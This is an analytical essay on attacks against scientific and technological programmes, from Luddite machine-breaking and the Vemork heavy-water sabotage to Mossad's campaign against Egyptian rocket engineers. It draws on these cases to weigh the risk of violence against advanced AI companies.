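# Violence and threats against scientific and technological programmes, and the risk to advanced AI projects

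## What counts as an attack on a technology programme

People have attacked scientific and technological programmes for more than two hundred years. English textile workers smashed knitting frames in 1811. During the Second World War, the Allies sent commandos, bombers and saboteurs against a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's nuclear research. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, sent bombs to computer scientists and geneticists. Israel's air force bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. American prosecutors accuse a Texas man of attacking the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a Molotov cocktail in April 2026. This history bears on how likely somebody is to attack a publicly known advanced artificial intelligence (AI) project, who would do it, and how the attack would affect the project.

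The number of attacks depends a good deal on what one counts. *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites a dataset of 194 terrorist incidents against infrastructure in the United States between 1970 and mid-2025. It also attributes 239 significant arsons and bombings between 1995 and 2010 to the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement. One movement can hardly have carried out more attacks than all groups combined over a longer period that includes those years, so the two figures must measure different things. Much of what the movement destroyed, such as experimental crops, would not count as infrastructure.

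### Terms

A technology programme is an organised effort to develop or build a technology, including its people, sites, suppliers and funders. For an AI company, these are the researchers and executives, offices, data centres (the buildings that house the computers AI runs on), chip makers, electricity supply and investors. An attack is the use of force against any of these, or against someone the attacker blames for the programme.

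A threat is an attack that somebody has declared or planned but not carried out, whether they were serious, lying or joking. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described American local officials receiving threats over data centres and residents being arrested after public meetings. The threats should be recorded as threats, but a rowdy meeting is ordinary politics, even if it ends in an arrest. In April 2026, somebody fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "No Data Centers", days after he had backed a data centre in his district. Gibson did not work for the project, but if the note gives the real motive, which no court has yet established, the shooting was still an attack on the programme through a supporter.

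Sabotage is deliberate damage to equipment, sites or supplies in order to stop or slow work. The attacker's purpose can be hard to determine. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr during the war of the 1980s, but according to Fuhrmann in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the raids were part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry. Bushehr therefore belongs in a list of attacks on nuclear sites, but probably not in a list of attempts to stop a country from getting nuclear weapons.

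A preventive strike is an attack by a state to stop a rival from gaining a capability. Politicians often mislabel this "preemption". *Striking First* (2006), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, distinguishes the two by motive. A state preempts when it believes an enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first. It strikes preventively when no attack is imminent but the balance of power is shifting against it, and it would rather fight now than later. RAND treats Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as the model case of preemption and its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as the classic case of prevention. International law accepts genuine preemption as self-defence but usually does not accept prevention. A state that bombed a rival's AI project to keep it from reaching some future capability would be acting preventively, even if its leaders described the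 threat as urgent.

A lone actor is a person who attacks without direction from a group. Researchers disagree about whether the term should also cover very small cells. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Bakker and de Roy van Zuijdewijn, 2015) reports on a workshop in The Hague that tried to settle a definition for a European database. Some participants wanted to include only single individuals, because people in groups radicalise one another and a person alone must radicalise some other way. Others wanted to include cells of two or three, because what matters to the police is whether plotters give themselves away by communicating with outsiders. The working definition included small cells, mainly so that the researchers would not exclude cases too early. The narrower definition is better for the question about AI, because two or three people can divide the work and keep each other to a plan, which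 makes them more like a movement than like one person acting alone. Under either definition, a lone actor may be inspired by other people's writings.

### Who attacks, and what they attack

States, organised movements and lone actors want different things from an attack, so success means something different for each. A government that strikes preventively wants to keep a weapon from its rival, so a raid that only makes headlines has failed. A movement can wait, and may hope to make the work harder to sustain year after year until an employer or a ministry gives in. A lone actor may not need to slow the programme at all. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the attack on Altman's home, allegedly wrote that he had to set an example if he was to encourage others to kill. An attack with that aim could succeed without delaying the programme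 or injuring anyone.

The line between movements and lone actors is sometimes blurred, because some movements reject leaders on principle. Lubrano's *Stop the Machines* (2025) finds this rejection of leaders among adherents of anti-technology extremism, the view that technology as a system must be destroyed, by violence if necessary. Individuals and small cells choose their own targets and share little beyond some reading. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* rightly cautions that two incidents do not establish a unified movement, even though the shooting in Indianapolis and the alleged attack on Altman's home came only four days apart.

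Lubrano divides anti-technology violence into attacks on individuals who represent technology and attacks on infrastructure and companies. It helps to divide infrastructure further into a programme's own sites and the supplies and power that reach them from outside, because an attacker can stop work at a site without damaging it. In 2024 a German group that calls itself the Vulkangruppe sabotaged the electricity supply of Tesla's car factory at Grünheide, near Berlin. Production stopped and the company evacuated 12,000 workers, as *Beyond Misuse* recounts, though nobody had damaged the production line. In 1944 saboteurs hurt the German nuclear programme by sinking a Norwegian ferry that was carrying heavy water, a material that German scientists needed for their reactor experiments.

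Guarding a programme's people, sites or supplies may lead an attacker to target one of the others instead, which terrorism researchers call target substitution. A fall in attacks on laboratories is therefore weak evidence that the overall threat has fallen, unless attacks on scientists have also been checked.

### Damage and delay

An attack can damage a programme's property, delay its work, lead to its cancellation, or cause people to leave it. News reports mostly describe the damage because it can be photographed the next day, but the extent of the damage is a poor guide to the other effects.

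Suppose a laboratory expects to finish a new battery in forty weeks, and in week ten an intruder wrecks a testing machine worth two million pounds. If the laboratory has an identical spare, the technicians install it over a weekend and finish on time, so the attack causes two million pounds of damage but no delay. If there is no spare and a replacement takes twelve weeks to arrive, the project may still finish on time if the machine isn't needed before week thirty, or it may finish twelve weeks late if all other work has to wait for the machine.

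Suppose instead that no intruder comes, but somebody sends the staff threatening letters. Half the technicians stay at home for two months, and the only two people who understand a crucial step resign. The machines are undamaged, but the battery is at least eight weeks late and may never be finished. Under the definitions above, this is not an attack on the laboratory.

The delay effect of an attack is how much later the programme reaches its goal than it would have without the attack. The battery arithmetic shows that this delay depends less on the force of the attack than on whether the programme had another way to reach its goal. Lubrano recommends building redundancy into infrastructure so that no single failure can bring down the whole system. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel bombed them, so one raid could set the programme back, whereas Iran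 had spread its work over half a dozen sites.

It also matters whether an attack delayed a single facility or the whole programme. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norwegian heavy-water plant in November 1943 and set back its production by a few months. Whether the raid delayed a German bomb at all depends on everything else the German programme lacked.

An attack can also drive away a programme's researchers and suppliers, which is harder to see than physical damage and may matter more. *Beyond Misuse* describes several documented cases in which animal-rights militants drove researchers out of their field. France, which had sold Iraq the Osirak reactor, refused further help to the Iraqi nuclear programme after the raid on it (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*). But losses to one programme do not necessarily set back the technology.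 An AI researcher who leaves a threatened company for a better-guarded competitor continues the same work, and if a government cancels one project, rival projects may hire its staff.

### Two ways to misread the record

The easiest mistake is to collect only the attacks and look for what they have in common. Geddes (1990) gives an example of this problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Many serious scholars had studied a handful of developing countries with very fast growth, such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that all of them kept their trade unions weak, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy to grow. Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 for repression and compared the scores with their growth between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth among East Asian countries, but only 7 per cent across the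 developing world as a whole, where more repression went with very slightly slower growth. Governments repressed labour just as often in slow-growing countries, which the scholars had not examined. Geddes claimed only that this simple test removed the evidence for the theory, not that it refuted the theory.

The same problem arises in judging whether publicity is dangerous, because a list of attacked programmes doesn't show how many public programmes were left alone. Suppose ten programmes were attacked, nine of them publicly known, and a thousand others were not attacked. If 900 of those thousand were also publicly known, then 9 of 909 public programmes and 1 of 101 secret ones were attacked, which is the same rate of just under one per cent. If only 500 of the thousand were public, the rates would be 9 in 509 and 1 in 501, and public programmes would have been attacked at nearly nine times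 the rate of secret ones.

This is why feared attacks that never happened deserve as much attention as bombings. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) lists the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. India, for instance, planned a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off. The list leaves out programmes that no state seriously considered attacking. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to compare rules for choosing which cases to study, and found that some rules identify the right cause much more reliably than others.

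Estimating the probability of an attack requires a base rate, which is how often attacks occur among all the programmes or sites that somebody could have attacked. No one has a base rate for anti-technology violence. Lubrano notes that no comprehensive global database of such attacks exists, and that existing databases often file them under other categories; many list even Kaczynski as an environmentalist.

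The rate of attacks also depends on whether it is measured per critic or per company, and a project's directors need the rate per company. *Beyond Misuse* concedes that hundreds of millions of people live with the anxieties it describes, while fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on a grievance about AI. Five attackers among two hundred million people would be one in forty million, which makes the danger look negligible. But there are only a few frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable models, and an angry person who wants a famous target will think of the same few names. A given company's chance of meeting a violent critic can therefore be quite high even if a given critic's chance of turning violent is minute. The company's risk is hard to estimate from a few incidents at a few companies.

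The other mistake is to credit violence with an outcome that politics or cost would have produced anyway. *Beyond Misuse* cites Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition and found that $98 billion worth of American data-centre projects were blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. That was nearly a year before the shooting in Indianapolis. If a developer now drops a project after an attack on a councillor, the attack may be the reason, but the developer may equally have been about to lose the vote.

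Measuring the effect of violence requires knowing what would have happened without it, which no archive records. Scholars can disagree widely even about a raid that plainly destroyed its target, such as the one on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making one. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on newer Iraqi sources and goes further, arguing that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. In her account, the raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later the country was on the threshold of a nuclear capability. It is therefore disputed whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer. The effects of violence can also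 be underestimated, because counts of people who left a field omit students who were scared off before they ever applied to a laboratory.

### What publicity might change

Public knowledge of a project could raise the risk of attack, because a possible attacker can learn that it exists, where it is and who leads it. Investigators say that Moreno-Gama carried a list of AI executives, board members and investors. Outsiders cannot compile such a list for a project they have never heard of, so secrecy should be good protection against lone actors and most movements.

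States are different, because they have spies. Secrecy has sometimes protected programmes from them: in the Gulf War of 1991, some Iraqi nuclear sites escaped American bombs partly because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were. But Israel bombed the Syrian reactor before it could operate, even though Syria had never announced it. Concealment may even provoke a strike. Fuhrmann argues that governments find a nuclear programme more threatening when the state behind it is opaque, and cites President George W. Bush, who gave Iran's "non-transparent" government as a reason why Iran must not have the bomb.

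Publicity may also lower the risk, for example by bringing police protection or giving opponents a chance to fight the project in court or at a council meeting. The best-known programmes also tend to be the largest and most consequential, so a determined enemy would have had reason to attack them even without the publicity. To separate the effect of fame from that of importance, a researcher would need to find famous programmes that were not attacked and obscure ones that were.

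## Machine-breaking in England, 1811–1832

English machine-breakers rarely had to search for targets, because knitting frames stood in village workshops and threshing machines in farmyards, and the neighbours knew who owned them. Thousands of employers each decided whether to use a machine, so attackers had no single project to stop and could slow the technology only by changing many employers' minds. They tried this on a large scale twice, in the Luddite campaign of textile workers, which began in 1811, and in the Swing riots of farm labourers, which began in 1830.

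### Knitters and croppers

The first Luddites were framework knitters in Nottinghamshire who had worked on machines for years, although "Luddite" now means somebody who dislikes new technology. They made stockings on frames that most of them rented, and sold their work to merchants called hosiers. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) traces the trouble to falling piece rates, to outsiders who increased the number of knitters by buying frames to rent out, and to a change in how hosiers used the wide frame. An ordinary frame knitted a stocking as a tube, while a wide frame produced flat cloth that less skilled workers could cut up and sew into stockings. Knitters had long accepted wide frames for making pantaloons, but they thought the "cut-up" stockings were shoddy and would ruin the trade.

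The croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth by shearing its raised surface by hand, had a simpler grievance. The new shearing frame did the same job by machine, and no change in how it was used would have saved their trade.

Both groups had looked to Parliament for protection. In the late 1770s the knitters petitioned for a law to regulate wages and apprentices, and when their bill failed they destroyed about 300 frames belonging to Samuel Need, a hosier who had given evidence against them. The croppers relied on old laws that restricted machinery and untrained labour in the woollen industry, until Parliament repealed them in 1809. Then the war with Napoleon closed the American market, the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, and food prices rose while work became scarce.

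### Ned Ludd's campaign

In February 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold, near Nottingham, broke into workshops and took the jack-wires out of frames, which stopped the frames without wrecking them. According to Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they left the wires in churches and would return them only if the hosiers behaved. The hosiers did not give way, and on 11 March knitters marched into Nottingham to complain. Later that day a crowd in Arnold broke 50 or 60 frames. Two weeks later the hosiers met, condemned the violence and recommended that the trade return to its old prices.

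This peace lasted until the autumn, when trade worsened and more hosiers turned to wide frames. Threatening letters arrived, increasingly signed "Ned Ludd". On 10 November men attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. Defenders drove them off with gunfire, killing one. The others regrouped, forced their way in and smashed the furniture and every wide frame, but left the standard frames alone.

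Some hosiers then raised their piece rates again, and the workmen published an address thanking by name the firms that had signed the agreement. Randall observes that this implied the Luddites would spare these firms' property. But the hosiers who paid the higher rates could not make the others pay them, and the attacks resumed whenever an agreement failed. By the beginning of February 1812, the *Nottingham Journal* reported nearly a hundred broken frames in a week. The Luddites destroyed nearly 1,000 frames in the first months of the campaign.

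The letters typically set a condition, and some set a deadline. One told a Yorkshire master named Smith to pull down his shearing frames by the end of the following week. Otherwise at least 300 men would come to destroy them, and would also burn his buildings for making them come. Ned Ludd was a legendary apprentice who had supposedly flattened a frame with a hammer, so anybody could write in his name. In May 1812 "E. Lud" threatened a clothier in Gloucestershire and boasted of having dealt with two local mills. The mills had burned down, apparently by accident, and the writer turned out to be a fifteen-year-old employee called Thomas Gardner. The judge at his trial blamed the press. Owners could not tell from such a letter whether a group or one person had sent it.

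In Yorkshire the attacks began near Huddersfield on 22 February 1812 and spread to Leeds. Griffin reports that within a fortnight the Luddites had destroyed, or the owners had disabled, most of the frames outside the largest mills. The Luddites then attacked the large mills. About 300 men wrecked one at Horbury on 9 April, but a few days later soldiers helped defend William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and two Luddites died in the fight. The croppers then resolved to kill the owners. Cartwright survived an attempt on his life, but gunmen fatally shot William Horsfall, who had installed shearing frames as early as 1807, on his way home from Huddersfield market. This is an early case of target substitution, because the croppers turned to murder only after failing to take a mill.

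### Troops, gallows and a failed bill

The government eventually deployed about 12,000 troops in the disturbed counties. In Nottingham, the town corporation and the hosiers also offered £2,000 in rewards for information, but this achieved so little that the corporation admitted failure. Most people there sympathised with the frame-breakers.

Parliament had already made frame-breaking punishable by up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. The Frame Breaking Act, passed on 20 March 1812, raised the penalty to death. Nottingham's town clerk had warned that this would backfire, since his informants refused to help if their evidence could hang a man. At the Nottinghamshire assizes that spring, judges had to apply the old law because the offences came before the new one. The court transported five men and acquitted the rest. Randall considers the Act useless for prosecution but thinks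 that fear of hanging and the extra troops quietened the county.

The Yorkshire trials led to far more executions. In January 1813 a special court at York sentenced three men to hang for Horsfall's murder, and fourteen more were hanged for the attack on Rawfolds and for armed robberies. Isolated attacks continued until 1816, but organised machine-breaking in the cloth trades was over.

Meanwhile the Nottinghamshire knitters had returned to lawful methods. They formed a committee, collected signatures across the county and got a bill to regulate their trade before Parliament. In April 1812 two men shot and wounded a hosier, William Trentham, who was said to have cut two women's wages and told them to complain to Ned Ludd. The House of Lords rejected the bill in July. Randall thinks the continuing disorder helped the hosiers defeat it. This would be a radical flank effect, in which a movement's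 violent fringe helps or harms its moderates. But the bill would probably have failed anyway, because Parliament had refused the knitters in the 1770s before they broke Need's frames, and in 1809 it was removing protections from workers.

### The Swing riots

The next major wave of machine-breaking came in the countryside. Farm labourers had earned up to half of their winter income from threshing, which loosens grain from its husk. They did it by hand with a flail until farmers began buying machines that needed far fewer workers.

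In August 1830 a group of labourers, craftsmen and small farmers in the Elham Valley in Kent went round the local farms and warned the owners to stop using threshing machines. Some owners complied, and on 24 August the group began destroying the machines of those who had not. The magistrates could have transported the offenders for seven years but gave them four days in gaol, partly because they feared reprisals. Griffin argues that workers elsewhere took the sentence as a vindication. The riots spread across southern and eastern England, along with demands for higher wages, arson, and threatening letters from the fictitious "Captain Swing".

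Some farmers sided with the rioters. Small farmers could not afford the machines that gave larger farms an advantage, and during earlier riots in East Anglia in 1822, one farmer had bribed labourers to break a threshing machine.

Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The courts heard 1,976 cases, imprisoned 644 people, transported 505 and executed 19. In some places these sentences provoked revenge attacks.

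### Did machines cause the riots?

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines contributed to the riots or were only a convenient target in a year of bad weather, poor harvests and revolution in France. They used data on 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. To locate the machines, they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning threshing machines, mostly to sell or let a farm that had one, and added machines from contemporary farming surveys. The probability of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with at least one recorded machine, compared with 13.6 per cent in parishes with none.

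This comparison could understate the machines' effect if farmers avoided buying them where labourers were already restless, or overstate it if something else encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to isolate the effect. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on light soils. Parishes on heavy clay thus had about half as many machines as those on light soil, for reasons unrelated to their labourers' mood. The two kinds of parish had been equally peaceful before 1830, but that year riots were more common in the light-soil parishes.

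From this difference, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots between 1830 and 1832. The figure looks too large, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots and a simple correlation gives fewer than 0.4 riots per machine. Much of the gap probably arises because the machine count comes from advertisements, and many machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these had advertised one. If the advertisements recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, 6.5 riots per recorded machine means roughly 0.7 per actual machine, which is more plausible.

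Using soil also has a weakness. Wheat parishes needed many workers at harvest but had little work for them in winter, which might have caused riots even without machines. The calm before 1830 is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the lack of winter work could have led to riots only in an unusually bad year. On balance, the machines were probably a substantial cause of the riots.

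Labourers also rioted less where they could look for work elsewhere. In the half of the parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed much of the common land, on which poor families had kept animals. In West Sussex nearly forty years passed between the first threshing mill and the riots, so the machine's arrival alone was not enough to start a revolt there.

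### Did the riots slow the machines?

Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian, wrote in 1952 that the farm labourers had been the most effective machine-breakers, because threshing machines never returned on the old scale. Griffin finds that in many districts the machines were not in general use again until the early 1840s. Farmers who repaired or replaced a machine were often targets of arson.

Voth and Caprettini (2017) estimated the size of the slowdown in an earlier version of the same study, *Rage Against the Machines*, which they revised in 2019. They counted advertisements for threshing and mowing machines in eight years between 1832 and 1853, and compared parishes by their distance from the nearest machine that rioters had broken. A parish at an average distance from the riots adopted 42 per cent more labour-saving machinery than an affected parish, and had a third more inventors who registered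 patents in the decade after the riots. The comparisons allowed for earlier machines and patents.

These results are weaker evidence than those on the causes of the riots, and the article published in 2020 omits them. Rioters broke machines where labour was plentiful and winter work scarce, and farmers in those places had less reason to buy a machine whether or not they were afraid. A frightened farmer might also have kept his machine but left it out of the advertisement.

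Collins, in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*, gives evidence that both the riots and cheap labour slowed the machine's spread. After 1830 many farmers stopped using their machines, either to placate the labourers or because their landlords ordered it. But Collins attributes the faster spread after 1835 to a growing demand for labour on farms, and later to migration from the countryside. By the 1880s machines threshed almost all the corn in Britain. The riots and cheap labour together may therefore have delayed the threshing machine by about ten years in the worst-affected districts.

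Earlier attacks on textile machines had also delayed their adoption in some places. Protests in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept the spinning jenny, which spun several threads at once, out of widespread use there until the late 1780s. In Lancashire, where a booming cotton industry gave displaced workers other jobs, resistance to the first jennies soon faded.

### Bargaining, revolution or futility

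Historians disagree about what the machine-breakers were doing. Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Workers scattered across dozens of villages could not easily hold a strike together, but by breaking an employer's equipment they could stop his production, cost him money and keep strike-breakers from replacing them. They could do this without objecting to the equipment itself. In 1789 striking miners near Newcastle destroyed pithead gear and pumping engines, although this equipment had not put anyone out of work.

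In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson interpreted Luddism as a political revolt against the government's abandonment of laws that had protected workers. He believed that in the north it shaded into an underground revolutionary movement. Luddites there raided houses for arms, and witnesses reported secret oaths and military drill. Delegates from the Midlands visited Yorkshire and Lancashire. But some of this evidence came from magistrates' spies, and Randall points out that workers in a dispute ordinarily sought support from other districts.

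The adoption data suggest that attacks on machines achieved something, even though the machines were adopted in the long run. This conflicts with an older view, which survives in the everyday use of "Luddite", that resistance was futile because the machines were bound to be adopted. "Bargaining by riot" best describes Nottinghamshire, where the knitters wanted better terms and got them for a few months at a time. The threshing labourers gained more, perhaps a decade's delay. The croppers gained least because they wanted the shearing frame gone, and the owners of the big mills would not give it up. The data cannot settle whether Thompson was right about a revolutionary underground, since a conspiracy and a wage dispute could slow adoption equally well.

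### Owners who gave in first

The campaigns had more effect than the number of broken machines suggests, because many owners gave in before they were attacked. Around Leeds in 1812, owners disabled their own frames. In Kent in 1830, some farmers stopped threshing by machine after a warning, and many others put their machines away after seeing what happened to their neighbours. Threats had worked even earlier in Yorkshire, where mill owners were slow to install shearing frames partly because they feared retaliation. The threats depended on the attacks, since each broken machine gave other owners a reason to take threatening letters seriously.

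An owner's response depended a good deal on his alternatives. A farmer who gave up his threshing machine lost fairly little, because he could hire men with flails, whom the parish might otherwise have had to support through the poor rates, a local tax. Cartwright, who had filled his mill with new machinery, chose to fight.

Nobody knows how many threats succeeded. Griffin warns that newspapers and officials recorded attacks much more reliably than threats, and a farmer who quietly obeyed a letter had no reason to publicise it. For the same reason, it is impossible to say what share of their threats the machine-breakers carried out. But farmers stayed cautious long after the riots. Collins finds that employers were still applying the lessons of 1830 in the 1860s, and many farmers who bought a threshing machine at first used it only for wheat and had men thresh the barley with flails.

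## Sabotage and threatened strikes against weapons programmes, 1940–1969

The German nuclear project of the Second World War got its heavy water from a single factory, the Vemork hydroelectric plant in southern Norway, whereas English machine-breakers had thousands of targets. Between November 1942 and February 1944 the Allies sent three missions against the plant and sank a ferry carrying its heavy water, and about 80 people died.

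### Why heavy water mattered

German scientists wanted heavy water, which contains a form of hydrogen about twice as heavy as usual, called deuterium, for a nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases fast neutrons, which split other uranium atoms much more readily once slowed down. Ordinary water slows neutrons but absorbs too many for a reactor that runs on natural uranium, while heavy water absorbs very few. Such a reactor would also turn some of its uranium into plutonium, which can be used to make a bomb.

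The Americans used very pure graphite instead of heavy water. But German measurements in 1941, probably on impure samples, suggested that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, so the Germans relied on heavy water. Vemork's owner, Norsk Hydro, produced it as a by-product of making hydrogen for fertiliser. French agents had removed the existing stock of about 185 kilograms shortly before Germany invaded Norway in April 1940. The Germans then expanded production, but a working reactor would need about five tonnes.

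### The attacks on Vemork

The British knew the heavy-water plant well from people who had run it. Jomar Brun, an engineer central to planning and running the plant, came to London during the war and helped prepare the raids.

On 19 November 1942 two British bombers set out for Norway, towing gliders with 34 men aboard. Both gliders and one of the bombers crashed. Forty-one men died, including crash survivors whom the Germans executed. The plant was untouched, and the Germans strengthened its defences because they now knew it was a target.

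A small Norwegian team led by Joachim Rønneberg, a 23-year-old officer, got inside on the night of 27 February 1943. They destroyed the equipment that concentrated the heavy water, along with about 500 kilograms of the liquid, and escaped. Nobody died. The Germans repaired the damage and resumed production within a few months.

American bombers attacked the Vemork plant in daylight on 16 November 1943. Most of their bombs missed, and about 20 Norwegian civilians died. The heavy-water equipment was in the basement and largely survived, but the raid damaged the power station and stopped production. The Germans expected more raids, so they decided to abandon production at Vemork and move the remaining heavy water to Germany.

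The barrels had to cross Lake Tinn on a railway ferry, the *Hydro*. Norwegian saboteurs sank it on 20 February 1944, choosing a Sunday because fewer passengers would be aboard. Fourteen Norwegians and four German soldiers died. The barrels held the equivalent of roughly 500 kilograms of heavy water, much of it diluted.

The amount of heavy water lost had little to do with the number of deaths. Rønneberg's team destroyed as much as the ferry sinking did, without killing anyone. The bombers destroyed very little but persuaded the Germans to leave, which the earlier sabotage had not done.

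### Was Germany close to a bomb?

Most historians think Germany was too far from a bomb for these losses to have determined whether it built one. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that nuclear weapons would not be ready in time to affect the war. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, came to much the same view that June after hearing from the physicist Werner Heisenberg. The first raid on Vemork came five months later. Germany never built the huge plants needed to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, on which the United States was spending most of its nuclear budget.

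Kurt Diebner, who led one of the German reactor groups, said after the war that the loss of Norwegian heavy water was the main reason they had failed to build a working reactor. He may well have been right. The last German experiment, at Haigerloch in the spring of 1945, used about a tonne and a half of heavy water and came fairly close to a self-sustaining chain reaction. Later calculations suggest that the reactor needed to be about 50% larger. The tonne lost at Vemork and on the ferry might have been enough to make it work, if the Germans had also found enough uranium. The attacks therefore probably delayed a working reactor, but even with one the Germans would still have been several years from a bomb.

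The Allies did not know this. As late as early 1944, their intelligence suggested that Germany might be well advanced towards an atomic weapon, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an American government history from the National Counterintelligence Center. The attacks were therefore a reasonable precaution, even though the danger turned out to be small.

### Two hundred suspected cases of sabotage

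The Americans feared similar attacks on the Manhattan Project, their own atomic bomb programme. Its production processes depended on one another so closely that a stoppage in one could hold up the rest. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told his staff to report any suspicion of sabotage to him immediately, and security officers investigated every fire, accident or breakdown that had no obvious innocent cause. The project's official history records about 200 suspected cases of sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) article *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*.

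Investigators did not definitely trace any case of suspected sabotage to enemy agents. When the first large magnets failed at a uranium plant in Tennessee, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt in its cooling system, which they blamed on the manufacturer. At another Tennessee plant, someone deliberately damaged vital electric cables during construction. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that nobody found the culprit, but the evidence pointed strongly to disgruntled employees.

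Japan interrupted the American atomic bomb project once, by accident. On 10 March 1945, one of the bomb-carrying balloons it was releasing across the Pacific struck a power line connected to the Hanford site in Washington state. Safety devices briefly shut down all three of the reactors that made the project's plutonium. The balloon's bombs did not explode, and there is no sign that Japan had aimed it at Hanford.

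The National Counterintelligence Center credits the project's precautions for this record, but Germany and Japan apparently never attempted an attack, so the guards had none to stop. The project's security staff found no Axis espionage during the war either, only what they called suspicious indications. If the Axis governments didn't know about the project, they had no reason to single it out.

Distance also protected the Americans. Saboteurs attacking Vemork could find shelter among the population of occupied Norway, whereas German agents had to cross an ocean and hide among enemies. Germany landed eight saboteurs on the American coast by submarine in June 1942, with orders to attack targets such as aluminium works. One of them went to the FBI, which arrested the whole group within two weeks.

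The Soviet Union did know about the project. By early 1943 it was receiving information from a laboratory in Berkeley, and its agents later reached the laboratories in Chicago and Los Alamos. But it was fighting Germany alongside the United States and wanted a bomb of its own, so it had more to gain from copying the American work than from stopping it.

American officials badly underestimated this espionage. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the official history, written in 1944, which claimed that prompt action had kept any substantial information from leaking. The page also praised the skill of the project's undercover agents, one of whom had worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years. Security officers caught some spies, but they did not learn until after the war about the espionage at Los Alamos, which was the most valuable to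 the Soviet Union.

### Letter bombs for rocket engineers

In July 1962 Egypt test-fired rockets and paraded them through Cairo. German engineers were developing the rockets at a military site called Factory 333, and some of them had worked on Nazi Germany's rockets. The display alarmed Israel, whose foreign intelligence service, Mossad, had underestimated the programme. Within weeks Mossad began Operation Damocles, a campaign against the Germans.

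Heinz Krug, whose company in Munich supplied the programme, disappeared that September. In November a letter bomb meant for Wolfgang Pilz, one of the leading engineers, maimed his secretary, and a parcel bomb killed five Egyptians at the factory. The following February, a gunman in Germany shot at Hans Kleinwächter, a guidance specialist, but missed. Other Germans received threats, some against their families.

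These threats led to the campaign's end. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested two men working for Mossad who had warned an engineer's daughter that her father should leave Egypt. One of them, Otto Joklik, was an Austrian who had worked on the project and told the Israelis that the rockets would carry radioactive waste. The arrests made the campaign public and embarrassed Israel in its dealings with West Germany. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion demanded that Mossad's chief, Isser Harel, resign, and the operation effectively stopped.

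The Germans did leave, though accounts differ on whether most had gone by the end of 1963 or left over the next couple of years. Egypt struggled to replace them. President Gamal Abdel Nasser did not want to depend on either the West or the Soviet Union for rockets, so he needed specialists who would come as individuals, and each of them now had to consider the danger to his family. No one knows how many turned down an Egyptian contract for that reason.

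The effect of this violence is uncertain, because Israel was also pressing West Germany to bring the engineers home, and well-paid jobs there gave them another reason to leave. The rockets still lacked a reliable guidance system, and Israeli military intelligence came to believe that Harel had exaggerated the danger. The campaign probably hastened the departures and may have hastened the end of a programme that was already failing.

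### American plans to stop the Chinese bomb

President John F. Kennedy feared a nuclear-armed China and mused to an adviser about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy its nuclear facilities. His national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed such discussions as talk. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to show that officials had gone much further, although historians still disagree about how seriously Kennedy himself considered force.

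In April 1963 the heads of the American armed forces listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options ranged from diplomacy and propaganda to blockade, sabotage by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, air attacks on nuclear sites and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In his covering memo, General Curtis LeMay called overt force unrealistic. China might retaliate, the United States would find an attack hard to justify abroad, and China could sign a test ban under pressure and then ignore it. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation would considerably improve the chances of success, but they doubted that Moscow would give it.

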